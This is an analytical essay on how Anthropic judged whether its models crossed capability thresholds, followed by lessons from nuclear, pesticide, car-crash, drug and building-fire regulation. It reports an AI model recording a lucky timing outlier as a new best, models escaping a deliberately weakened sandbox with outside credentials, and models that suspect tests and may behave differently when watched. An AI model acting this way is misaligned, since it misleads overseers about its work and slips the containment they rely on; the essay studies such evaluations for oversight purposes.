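Two months later Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it reported the answers without following up, so METR's objection to one-sided follow-up no longer applied.

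Conversations with employees and observation of their work replaced the survey as the main evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination, used them to judge that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company called this an informed judgement but admitted that its basis was hard to show outsiders, because the model did so well on anything precise enough to be a formal test.

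Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one session, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, and still found mistakes after asking it to check its work. In another, the model gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's software interface behaves, when a single test call would have shown how it behaves. While optimising a program, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky timing, and recorded an outlier as a new best.

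These examples are easier to assess than a survey answer, and they suggest that the model needs supervision. However, Anthropic chose them to illustrate a conclusion it had already reached, and they don't show how often such failures happen. External testers got more mixed results. On an unpublished machine learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement what the model did. They also reported that it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The model had little time to run experiments, so the result is a lower bound.

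### Testing for a doubling of AI progress

The threshold also covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress caused by automated research. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a measure of whether its models were improving faster than before.

The measure adapts the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places candidates and exam questions on the same scale. Here the models are the candidates and the benchmarks are the questions. In a common form of the theory,

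expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where a determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Anthropic fitted its version to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers.

Anthropic then plots the capability of each record-setting model against its date. It fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means capability has been rising twice as fast among the later models.

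The ratio is sensitive to the newest model's score. Suppose earlier models gained 12 points a year and the latest gained 8 points in four months, or 24 points a year. The ratio is then 2, but it would be 1.5 if the latest model's true gain were 6 points and 2.5 if it were 10. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models it used as the point where the line bends.

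Saturation also makes the newest score uncertain. With a = 1, a model 4 points above a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 98.2%, and one 5 points above it 99.3%. By contrast, a one-point gain starting at the benchmark's difficulty would raise the score from 50% to 73%. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, so small errors in those benchmarks could shift its estimated ability a lot.

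Anthropic intends the measure to rule out a speedup from AI, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't be speeding it up. But AI could be making up for a slowdown. Suppose ideas become harder to find, so that progress without AI would fall from 12 points a year to 6, and AI brings it back to 12. The ratio would be 1 even though AI had doubled the pace. The wording Anthropic adopted in April compares progress with what the company would expect if AI contributed little, so this case should count as crossing the threshold, but the ratio wouldn't show it.

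The ratio had risen with Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could not use it to rule out that AI had doubled the pace. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that this had not happened.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Staff who had made these advances said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic considered this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information than it published.

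Anthropic also pointed out that the ratio is backward-looking. Any AI contribution to building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so even if AI had caused an acceleration, one of those models would be responsible. This is correct but hardly reassuring, because Anthropic would then have crossed the threshold without noticing. The measure also cannot show what a new model contributes until that model has helped to build a successor, although Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in any feedback loop.

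Its third argument concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic said this did not amount to a doubling of progress, because research also needs computing power, and estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the observed uplift. We can work out what this implies if we assume, as a simplification, that

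progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^k

If 40-fold productivity is needed to double progress, k is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. Fourfold productivity then speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. If k were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double progress and the model would be at the threshold. So the conclusion depends heavily on k, which Anthropic estimated but did not state in the report. It also depends on the fourfold gain, which is self-reported, and METR distrusts answers of this kind. If people exaggerate, though, the true multiplier is lower.

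Anthropic investigated early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and in some cases the model had carefully carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledged a selection effect, since it had followed up only on positive claims. Staff might also have overlooked some of the model's contributions.

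Together, these arguments make an AI-driven doubling in April 2026 seem unlikely, but outsiders can check very little of the case. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### An estimate of 1.9

Anthropic reached the same conclusion in later reports. In July 2026, it found that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research and not close to replacing its researchers. For Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic wrote that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and that external testing supported this finding. Requiring a doubling to be sustained prevents a single unusual model from triggering the threshold. But Anthropic's summary did not specify how long the doubling must last, and waiting to confirm it is risky because a feedback loop could speed up progress further in the meantime.

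Anthropic announced its next models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company again decided that they did not cross the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews model reports in detail, disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing an estimate that METR had published a few days earlier. By his account, METR found that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3.

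An estimate of 1.9 neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out if the plausible range runs up to 3. METR may also have measured something slightly different from what Anthropic's policy describes, such as the pace of research work rather than of capability gains. But the result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April estimate that a doubling was still a long way off, unless the newer models changed the situation quickly.

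The precautionary approach would be to treat the threshold as crossed, as Anthropic did in biology in 2025. Mowshowitz accepted the company's other main conclusions about Mythos 5.2, including that the model was below the threshold for novel biological weapons, so his objection does not come from a general distrust of Anthropic's decisions.

### Models that suspect a test

Mythos 5.2 shows another reason why results may not settle a question. Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment), where most tasks could only be solved by escaping. According to Help Net Security, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This appears to be a large improvement.

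The new models voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. A low breakout rate could therefore mean that the models rarely break out, or that they rarely do so when they detect a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Besides these evaluations, it draws on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, external testing and studies of the models' internal workings.

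Researchers can partly estimate how much a model's recognition of a test affects its results. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising an evaluation and repeated its behavioural tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the company as reporting modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Mowshowitz agreed that this recognition was not yet distorting the results much. However, the experiment gives a correction for only one model, and a model that suspects tests more often would need a new correction.

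### Changing what a threshold triggers

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, citing the difficulty of interpreting tests as one reason. The original policy had tied a set of safeguards to each capability threshold, and Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected, and described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could add safeguards in response to its own uncertainty, but it could not use that uncertainty to convince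 anyone else.

Anthropic gave two other reasons. The political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited, for example, a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

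The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals that Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments and promises to grade itself on. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering its models and safeguards together, with external review in certain circumstances. Anthropic must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it said its model reports would focus less on whether a test rules a capability in or out and more on the overall level of risk.

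The change helps because a yes-or-no answer can hide a lot of uncertainty, while a risk report can explain how weak safeguards and a borderline capability combine. An external reviewer also gets a whole argument to examine, as METR did. But ambiguity alone doesn't justify softer commitments. A company that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold could commit to acting whenever it can't rule a crossing out, which is roughly what Anthropic did with ASL-3. That commitment is unattractive at higher levels because of the cost of the safeguards. The case for the new policy therefore rests more on Anthropic's other two reasons than on the state of testing.

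Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called Anthropic's May 2026 rewording of its threshold for novel biological weapons "another weakening" of the policy. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. By his account, the new one covers only models that can functionally substitute for scarce human expertise, so other kinds of help no longer count. He also criticised Anthropic for presenting the change as a clarification in the model report.

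Anthropic had given its answer in April, before it changed the wording. It wrote that, under a very literal reading of the old wording, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help because they made people more productive in general. It said it had always meant more help than that, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert. The new wording may well describe what Anthropic had in mind, but it is harder to meet than the old wording, and outsiders could only hold the company to what it had published.

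### Whether the reports support their conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, another critic of the companies' evaluation reports, has argued that the reports present results without explaining how they support the conclusion that a model is safe. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about several of Anthropic's models. He says the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and it then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. He adds that most of these decisions are good.

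In a biology planning exercise, teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing their submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another). But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold and asked what higher number would have put it above.

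This criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had said it would consider a model plausibly capable of helping with novel weapons if at least a third of its expert testers, and no fewer than three, gave it the top rating for uplift. None did. In a separate exercise, biologists drew up scenarios for catastrophic attacks. The result would have counted as notable if graders had judged even one plan both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out. These are usable falsification conditions for single tests, but Anthropic did not say how it would combine the results if they disagreed, and one did conflict with the others. On a test of designing biological sequences, the model exceeded the first of two cut scores, the 75th percentile of skilled human participants. Anthropic regarded that ability as necessary but not sufficient for the threat.

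The criticism is stronger for automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that he saw no sign of Anthropic fixing this. Anthropic doesn't really dispute the saturation, and in April it acknowledged that its judgements relied increasingly on subjective impressions instead of easily interpreted results. It argues that better evidence is hard to obtain and that some of its evidence is too sensitive to publish.

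Another difficulty is that errors carry over when developers assess a model by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic supported its finding for Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5, and placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold for novel weapons partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz considers this kind of reasoning sound, and it is, as long as the judgement about the earlier model was right.

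Outside review could find such errors, but so far it is only occasional. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so. He also thought that Anthropic had conceded versions of several of his objections without changing its conclusions. A company can reasonably do this if the objections are too small to matter, but it needs to show readers why they are.

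### Questions for an outside reviewer

A reviewer who has to decide whether a developer's conclusion follows from its evidence could start with these questions.

1. Which result would have led to the opposite decision, and when did the developer write it down? If nobody can name one, the tests probably didn't determine the outcome.

2. Has the developer ruled the capability out, or only failed to find it? The reviewer should also check whether the developer applies the same standard in biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

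3. Could the people making the judgement have expressed a probability low enough to justify the decision? A survey needs answer options on both sides of the level at which the developer would act.

4. Did the developer examine reassuring answers as closely as alarming ones? One simple check is to re-interview a random sample of respondents, without telling the interviewer what they first answered.

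5. How much of the evidence existed on the day of the decision? If the argument depends on what happened after release, it can't justify releasing the next model.

6. What is the upper end of the estimate, and which assumption moves it most? For AI research, the reviewer should ask for the assumed relationship between productivity and progress, and recalculate the result with a less favourable one.

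7. When did anyone last test a model directly against the threshold? The reviewer should trace each "no more capable than" back to that test and add up the differences along the way.

8. Would the model have crossed the threshold as it was worded a year ago? If so, the developer should have to defend the new wording separately from the test results.

9. What did the developer withhold from the reviewer, and could it have stopped the review from appearing? Reviewers should publish the answer with their findings, including any conclusion they could reach only by relying on evidence of their own.

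## How regulated industries linked tests to vaguely worded limits

Regulators of reactors, pesticides, cars, medicines and buildings have worked for decades under legal limits about as vague as "meaningful uplift". They had to decide which test results would satisfy phrases such as "unreasonable risk", and in several cases later deaths showed whether they had chosen well. Their methods differ considerably in how much evidence they need, which matters for AI because developers have few records of the harms they want to prevent.

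### Nuclear power: "no significant additional risk"

In 1954 Congress told nuclear regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left them to decide what that meant. For more than twenty years they relied on cautious engineering and did not state how much risk remained. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an advisory committee urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider numerical goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes what followed.

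In 1986 the commission adopted the goal that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants, and restated it as two numerical objectives. For the average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Later guidance expresses these limits as yearly risks of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million, which implies background risks of about 1 in 2,000 for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer.

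The commission chose a figure, 0.1%, low enough that people living nearby would have no special reason to worry. It did not claim that a plant above that figure would pose a significant risk, so the objective works like a rule-out score.

A risk of 5 in 10 million is too small to observe directly, so analysts estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways equipment and operators can fail, assigns each a probability and combines them. Estimating deaths also requires assumptions about the surrounding population and how quickly it could evacuate, so regulators usually use two substitute measures. One is the frequency of core damage, with a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The other is the frequency of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate and could harm them promptly, with a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per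 reactor-year.

A single multiplication links the second stand-in to the first health objective:

yearly risk of prompt death = frequency of a large early release × chance that such a release kills a given person nearby

At the guideline frequency, a plant meets the objective as long as that chance is no more than 5%, since 0.00001 × 0.05 is 5 in 10 million. The industry research body EPRI cites a study of severe accidents that put the chance far lower, at 1.5 in a million, for the most serious releases expected at one plant. The yearly risk there would be about one 30,000th of the objective. If the study is right, the stand-in is much stricter than the objective for prompt deaths requires.

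The commission had first tried another stand-in, a "large release" that should happen less than once in a million years, and its staff spent years trying to define "large". One proposal was a release that could kill at least one person outside the plant. If 1,000 people lived within a mile and such a release killed one of them once in a million years, the average neighbour's yearly risk would be 1 in a billion, or 1/500 of the limit set by the objective. In 1993 the staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commission let them stop. The advisory committee had warned against this kind of mismatch. It wanted each lower-level goal to be consistent with the one above, simpler than it, and not so conservative that it amounted to a new policy. Anyone who sets a cut score for a capability threshold could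 use the same checks.

A more serious gap is that both objectives count only deaths. Staff pointed out in 1997 that no goal covered land contamination, a major consequence of the Chernobyl accident. They raised the issue again in 2000 and after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The commission chose to update its guidance on costs and benefits instead, and according to the NRC history, the policy statement has not changed since 1986. A plant can therefore meet both objectives even though no one has decided how much risk of losing a region's farmland is acceptable.

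The risk estimates are also less certain than the limits they are compared with. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of nuclear regulation, gives the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, then revised this to only twice as likely. The commission decided in 1990 that the uncertainties were too large for numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements. It has used the objectives mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough.

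For some new reactors, the commission has returned to a limit stated in words. Its Part 53 rules are optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires risk metrics that meet objectives acceptable to the commission and "provide an appropriate level of safety", but it gives no number. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) explained that the 1986 objectives are one acceptable approach and that applicants may propose others. A technical reason for this flexibility is that "core damage" may have no clear meaning in a reactor whose fuel is already molten.

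One commenter wanted a specific number, and others thought it unrealistic to expect an applicant to develop a risk metric during a single licence application when the commission had taken years to develop its own. Another could not see where the figures of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million came from, although the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains how they were derived. AI developers similarly write their own thresholds, but a reactor company needs the regulator to accept its metric before it gets a licence.

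### Pesticides: "reasonable certainty" of no harm

Since 1996, American law has allowed pesticide residues on food only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finds a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from exposure. The law does not specify how certain the EPA must be. In practice, toxicologists give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest one that causes no observable harm, known as the no-effect level. They divide this dose by safety factors, usually 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others.

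Suppose rats receive 5, 20 or 80 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight each day, and only the two higher doses damage their livers. The no-effect level is 5 milligrams per kilogram, and dividing it by 100 gives an acceptable human dose of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, or 3 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram adult. The 1996 law adds a further factor of 10 to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. With that factor, the limit for a 15-kilogram child is 0.075 milligrams a day. If the child's normal diet would contain 0.1 milligrams a day, the residue limits are too high.

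The factor of 100 began as a convention. Lehman and Fitzhugh of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defended it in *100-Fold Margin of Safety* (1954) on general grounds, such as differences between species and the presence of sick people in any population. Researchers later compared how animals and people process drugs, and found the convention roughly reasonable for many substances. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme then split in two each of the factors of 10 that make up the 100. The 10 for species became 4 for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and 2.5 for how sensitive the tissues are. Regulators use these cautious defaults unless a company produces evidence for a smaller factor. If studies show that people and rats clear a pesticide equally fast, regulators can replace the 4 with 1, which lowers the combined factor from 100 to 25 and raises the acceptable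 dose in the example to 0.2 milligrams per kilogram.

The no-effect level shares a statistical flaw with AI tests, which is that small samples can miss real effects. If none of 10 animals shows harm, the true rate of harm at that dose could still be as high as 26% (one-sided 95% bound). With 50 animals, the bound is 6%. Smaller studies therefore tend to produce higher no-effect levels, and a company that tests fewer animals may get a looser limit.

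To correct this, regulators increasingly use a benchmark dose. They fit a curve to the results from all the groups and use it to estimate the dose that would cause a chosen amount of harm, such as an effect in 10% of animals. They then take the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval. In the rat example, the benchmark dose might be 8 milligrams per kilogram with a lower limit of 4, which gives an acceptable human dose of 0.04. Testing fewer animals would widen the interval and reduce the acceptable dose, so the company now gains by testing more.

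Neither method helps if toxicologists look for the wrong effect. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable intake of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, by a factor of 20,000. It had relied on kidney effects but now gave most weight to changes in the immune cells of mice. Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed and set a level 1,000 times higher than the European one. Both differences are much larger than a safety factor of 100. In 2010 an expert committee of the United Nations' health and food agencies withdrew its tolerable intake for lead because it could no longer identify one that would protect health.

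The law also sets a default for when the evidence is unclear. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not keep allowing residues of the insecticide chlorpyrifos while it remained undecided about harm to children's brains, because the law permits a residue only if the agency has found it safe. The EPA then revoked all the limits that had allowed residues on food. Another appeals court overturned that decision in 2023, ruling that the agency had not properly considered keeping some uses. The default prevented the EPA from avoiding a decision by waiting for more studies, though it did not end the dispute.

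### Car crashes: "unreasonable risk" and the Head Injury Criterion

The 1966 law on vehicle safety aims to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of death or injury in crashes. It also requires safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", so the regulator, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), could not simply tell manufacturers to make cars reasonably safe. Standard 208, which covers protection of people inside the car, uses dummies with instruments in staged crashes. For the head, the instruments record acceleration, and engineers convert the recording into a Head Injury Criterion, or HIC:

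HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration from t₁ to t₂)^2.5

Acceleration is measured in multiples of gravity (g) and time in seconds. A computer calculates the result for every interval up to 15 milliseconds long and keeps the largest. The limit is 700 for a dummy the size of an average man. Before a revision in 2000, the limit was 1,000, with intervals of up to 36 milliseconds.

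If a head undergoes a steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds, the HIC is 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 418, and the car passes. At 80 g, the HIC is about 859, and the car fails. Raising the acceleration by a third roughly doubles the score because the exponent gives extra weight to short, violent blows.

Researchers based the exponent on experiments at Wayne State University, where they dropped the heads of cadavers onto hard surfaces and recorded which combinations of acceleration and duration fractured the skull. Later analysts fitted curves to cadaver tests to turn a HIC value into a probability of injury. NHTSA uses this one in its star ratings for new cars:

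P(serious head injury) = Φ((ln HIC − 7.452) / 0.740)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and "serious" means at least level 3 on a six-level injury scale. A HIC of 350 corresponds to a risk of about 1.6%, 700 to 11% and 1,000 to 23%. Anyone who thinks 11% is too high for a crash of this severity can therefore propose a lower limit and show how much it would reduce the risk, which few AI thresholds allow.

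The curve is based on a modest number of bodies, many of them elderly, and skull fracture is an imperfect guide to brain injury. But regulators can compare crash tests with real crashes. A 1994 NHTSA study found that when a car with good crash-test results collided head-on with one that had poor results, the driver of the better-scoring car was about 20–25% less likely to die. This is evidence for the ratings as a whole, including chest measurements, rather than for HIC alone, but it is still much better than any evidence available for a biology benchmark.

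In 1972 an appeals court rejected an early version of the standard. It agreed with Chrysler and other manufacturers that NHTSA had described the crash-test dummy so loosely that two laboratories could get different results from the same car. The agency then had to specify the dummy in far more detail. An AI capability threshold that doesn't specify who is using the model or how much time they have would probably fail the same legal test.

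A worse problem came from the choice of dummy. The standard required cars to protect an average-sized male dummy without a seat belt in a 30 mph crash, and manufacturers met it with powerful air bags. These could kill a child or a short driver who sat too close. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, air bags caused more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, mostly in cars built before 1998. Some of these deaths happened because manufacturers had designed the air bags to protect the average-sized man used in the test. NHTSA allowed weaker air bags from 1997, and in 2000 it added tests with small female and child dummies. NHTSA estimates that air bags had saved about 50,000 people in the United States by 2017, far more than they had killed.

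Other gaps have lasted longer. *Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall, 2011) found that women wearing seat belts had 47% higher odds of severe injury than men in comparable crashes. HIC also does not measure rotation of the head, which can tear brain tissue without breaking the skull. NHTSA researchers proposed a separate measure for rotation in 2013, more than forty years after the agency adopted HIC.

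### Medicines: an effect that patients can feel

American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims. Patients mostly care about effects such as living longer or feeling better, which can take years to measure. Drug companies therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory result or a scan, that should predict those effects.

In the 1980s, irregular heartbeats seemed a good surrogate for the risk of death after a heart attack. Patients who had frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. The FDA approved both drugs, and doctors came to prescribe them for patients whose extra beats caused no symptoms, assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The evidence for this assumption was a correlation among patients who had not taken the drugs.

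The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested the assumption. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs and checked that they suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to stay on an active drug or switch to a placebo. Everyone in the main comparison had therefore passed the surrogate test. Some cardiologists thought it unethical to give these patients a placebo.

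Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the results after an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths from arrhythmia | Deaths from other heart problems | Other deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 43 | 17 | 3 | 63 (8.3%) |
| Placebo | 743 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 26 (3.5%) |

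The figures for heart problems include cardiac arrests that doctors reversed. The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial longer but also did harm. In its first two weeks of use, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

The original correlation was real, because extra beats are often a sign of heart damage, which can be fatal. But the drugs removed the sign without repairing the damage, and they changed how electrical signals travel through the heart, which could set off a fatal rhythm. Fleming and DeMets (1996) described this general problem in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*. A treatment can improve a surrogate that is not on the causal path to the disease, or affect patients through another path that the surrogate does not capture.

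AI developers could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose that existing models that score higher on a virology test give novices more help. A developer then removes virology papers from a new model's training data, and its score falls. The correlation across earlier models does not show that the new model is less dangerous, because it might still be good at finding the papers online and explaining them. The developer would need to test the new model with novices, just as the CAST investigators had to count deaths.

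The FDA now distinguishes surrogates by the strength of their evidence. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval. Blood pressure is validated because trials of several kinds of drug have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, which is available for drugs that treat serious conditions and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company then generally has to confirm the benefit in a further trial. Other surrogates can't support approval until they have better evidence. In its published list, the FDA gives the disease, patients and type of drug for which it has accepted each surrogate, because a measure that works for one drug may fail for another.

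Confirmatory trials have often been slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a larger trial found no benefit, but the agency did not manage to withdraw approval until 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a company to start the confirmatory trial before approval. It also requires progress reports about every six months and provides a faster way to withdraw drugs whose benefits companies fail to confirm.

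### Building fires: walls that "adequately resist" the spread of fire

England's building regulations require external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height, use and position. Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety, gave designers of buildings taller than 18 metres two main ways to comply. They could rely on a large-scale fire test of a complete wall system or follow separate rules for its parts. Those rules required the outer surface to reach "Class 0" and any insulation product or "filler material" to be of "limited combustibility".

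The Class 0 rating came from small laboratory tests that measured how far flames spread across a sample and how much heat the sample added to a fire. These tests were a reasonable check on wall linings inside a room, but a cladding panel with a thin aluminium skin could do well on them whatever was inside it, because the flame touched only the metal. The limited combustibility requirement was much stricter because it concerned how the material itself burned.

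Seventy-two people died after fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns fiercely. In 2008, a respected product certification body had certified that the panel could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) examined how such a panel could appear to comply.

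The government had already seen strong evidence that Class 0 was the wrong test. In 2001 it commissioned large-scale experiments in which a wall with this type of panel burned violently. The Inquiry found that officials kept the results confidential and left Class 0 in the guidance. After a fire at another London block, Lakanal House, killed six people in 2009, a coroner asked the government to make Approved Document B clearer. The government had not finished this work when Grenfell Tower burned.

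Manufacturers also hid important facts about their tests. Arconic, which made the cladding panels on Grenfell Tower, had tests from the mid-2000s showing that the panels performed far worse in fire when folded into the box-like shape later used on the tower. The Inquiry concluded that the company had deliberately concealed this. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large-scale test with a wall that included fire-resistant boards, but left the boards out of its description of the test. An AI developer could do something similar by testing a model behind a strong safety filter and reporting the score as if the model had been tested alone.

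The dispute was over whether "filler material" included the plastic core of a panel. Days after the fire, the government wrote to building owners that it did, and that the guidance had therefore never allowed such cores on tall buildings. The official responsible for the guidance told the Inquiry that he had added the word "filler" in 2006 with panel cores in mind. But it appeared in a paragraph headed "insulation", alongside gaskets and sealants, and much of the industry assumed that the Class 0 rule covered the whole panel. At a meeting in 2014, cladding specialists warned the official that designers might be using these panels on tall buildings. He agreed to publish a clarification, but none appeared before the fire.

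Designers and inspectors had also come to treat the guidance, Approved Document B, as law. The law required the wall itself to "adequately resist" fire, and a wall could fail to do so even if it followed a plausible reading of the guidance. The Inquiry recommended that the guidance carry a clear warning that following it will not necessarily satisfy the regulations.

The government's main remedy was to ban materials below the top two European fire classes, A1 and A2, from the external walls of new residential buildings with a storey 18 metres or more above ground. The ban has applied since December 2018 and covers nearly all wall materials, with exceptions for items such as seals and window frames. In 2022 the government extended it to hotels and hostels, and prohibited panels with a polyethylene core on new buildings of any height or use. It removed Class 0 from the guidance in March 2025.

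The ban still depends on laboratory tests, but they measure something closer to the hazard. One burns a sample completely and records the energy it releases. A class A2 material can release only about 3 megajoules per kilogram, whereas polyethylene releases about 46. When the laboratory tests the core separately, a metal skin can't mask that difference. However, designers of tall flats can no longer use a combustible wall system even if it has passed a large-scale test. The 18-metre cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, since the fire risk does not jump at that height.

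### Which remedies AI developers could use

The five remedies differ most in how much they depend on records of actual harm.

| Remedy | Example | Records of harm it needs | Use for severe AI risks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical restatement | 0.1% of other accident risks | None to choose the number, but some evidence to check whether a plant meets it | A regulator could set a number, but could check it only roughly |
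| Safety factors | Dividing an animal dose by 100 | Some, to show that the factor is large enough | As a convention, for measures with a true zero |
| Empirical curve | HIC and the probability of head injury | Many paired measurements of test result and injury | Only for harmless substitutes and some cybercrime |
| Validated surrogate | Blood pressure and strokes | Trials that count the final outcome | Not for catastrophes |
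| Prohibition | Combustible cladding on tall flats | Enough to identify the hazard, not its frequency | Where inspectors can check a clear property |

Validated surrogates are the hardest of these approaches to apply to AI, because nobody can run a trial in which the outcome is an epidemic, and a test validated for one model might not work for a model built differently. AI regulators could copy accelerated approval, in which a company may proceed on a weaker measure if it has already started a better study, and loses permission if that study fails. This would suit a model that the developer runs on its own servers, but it would not work for one whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it.

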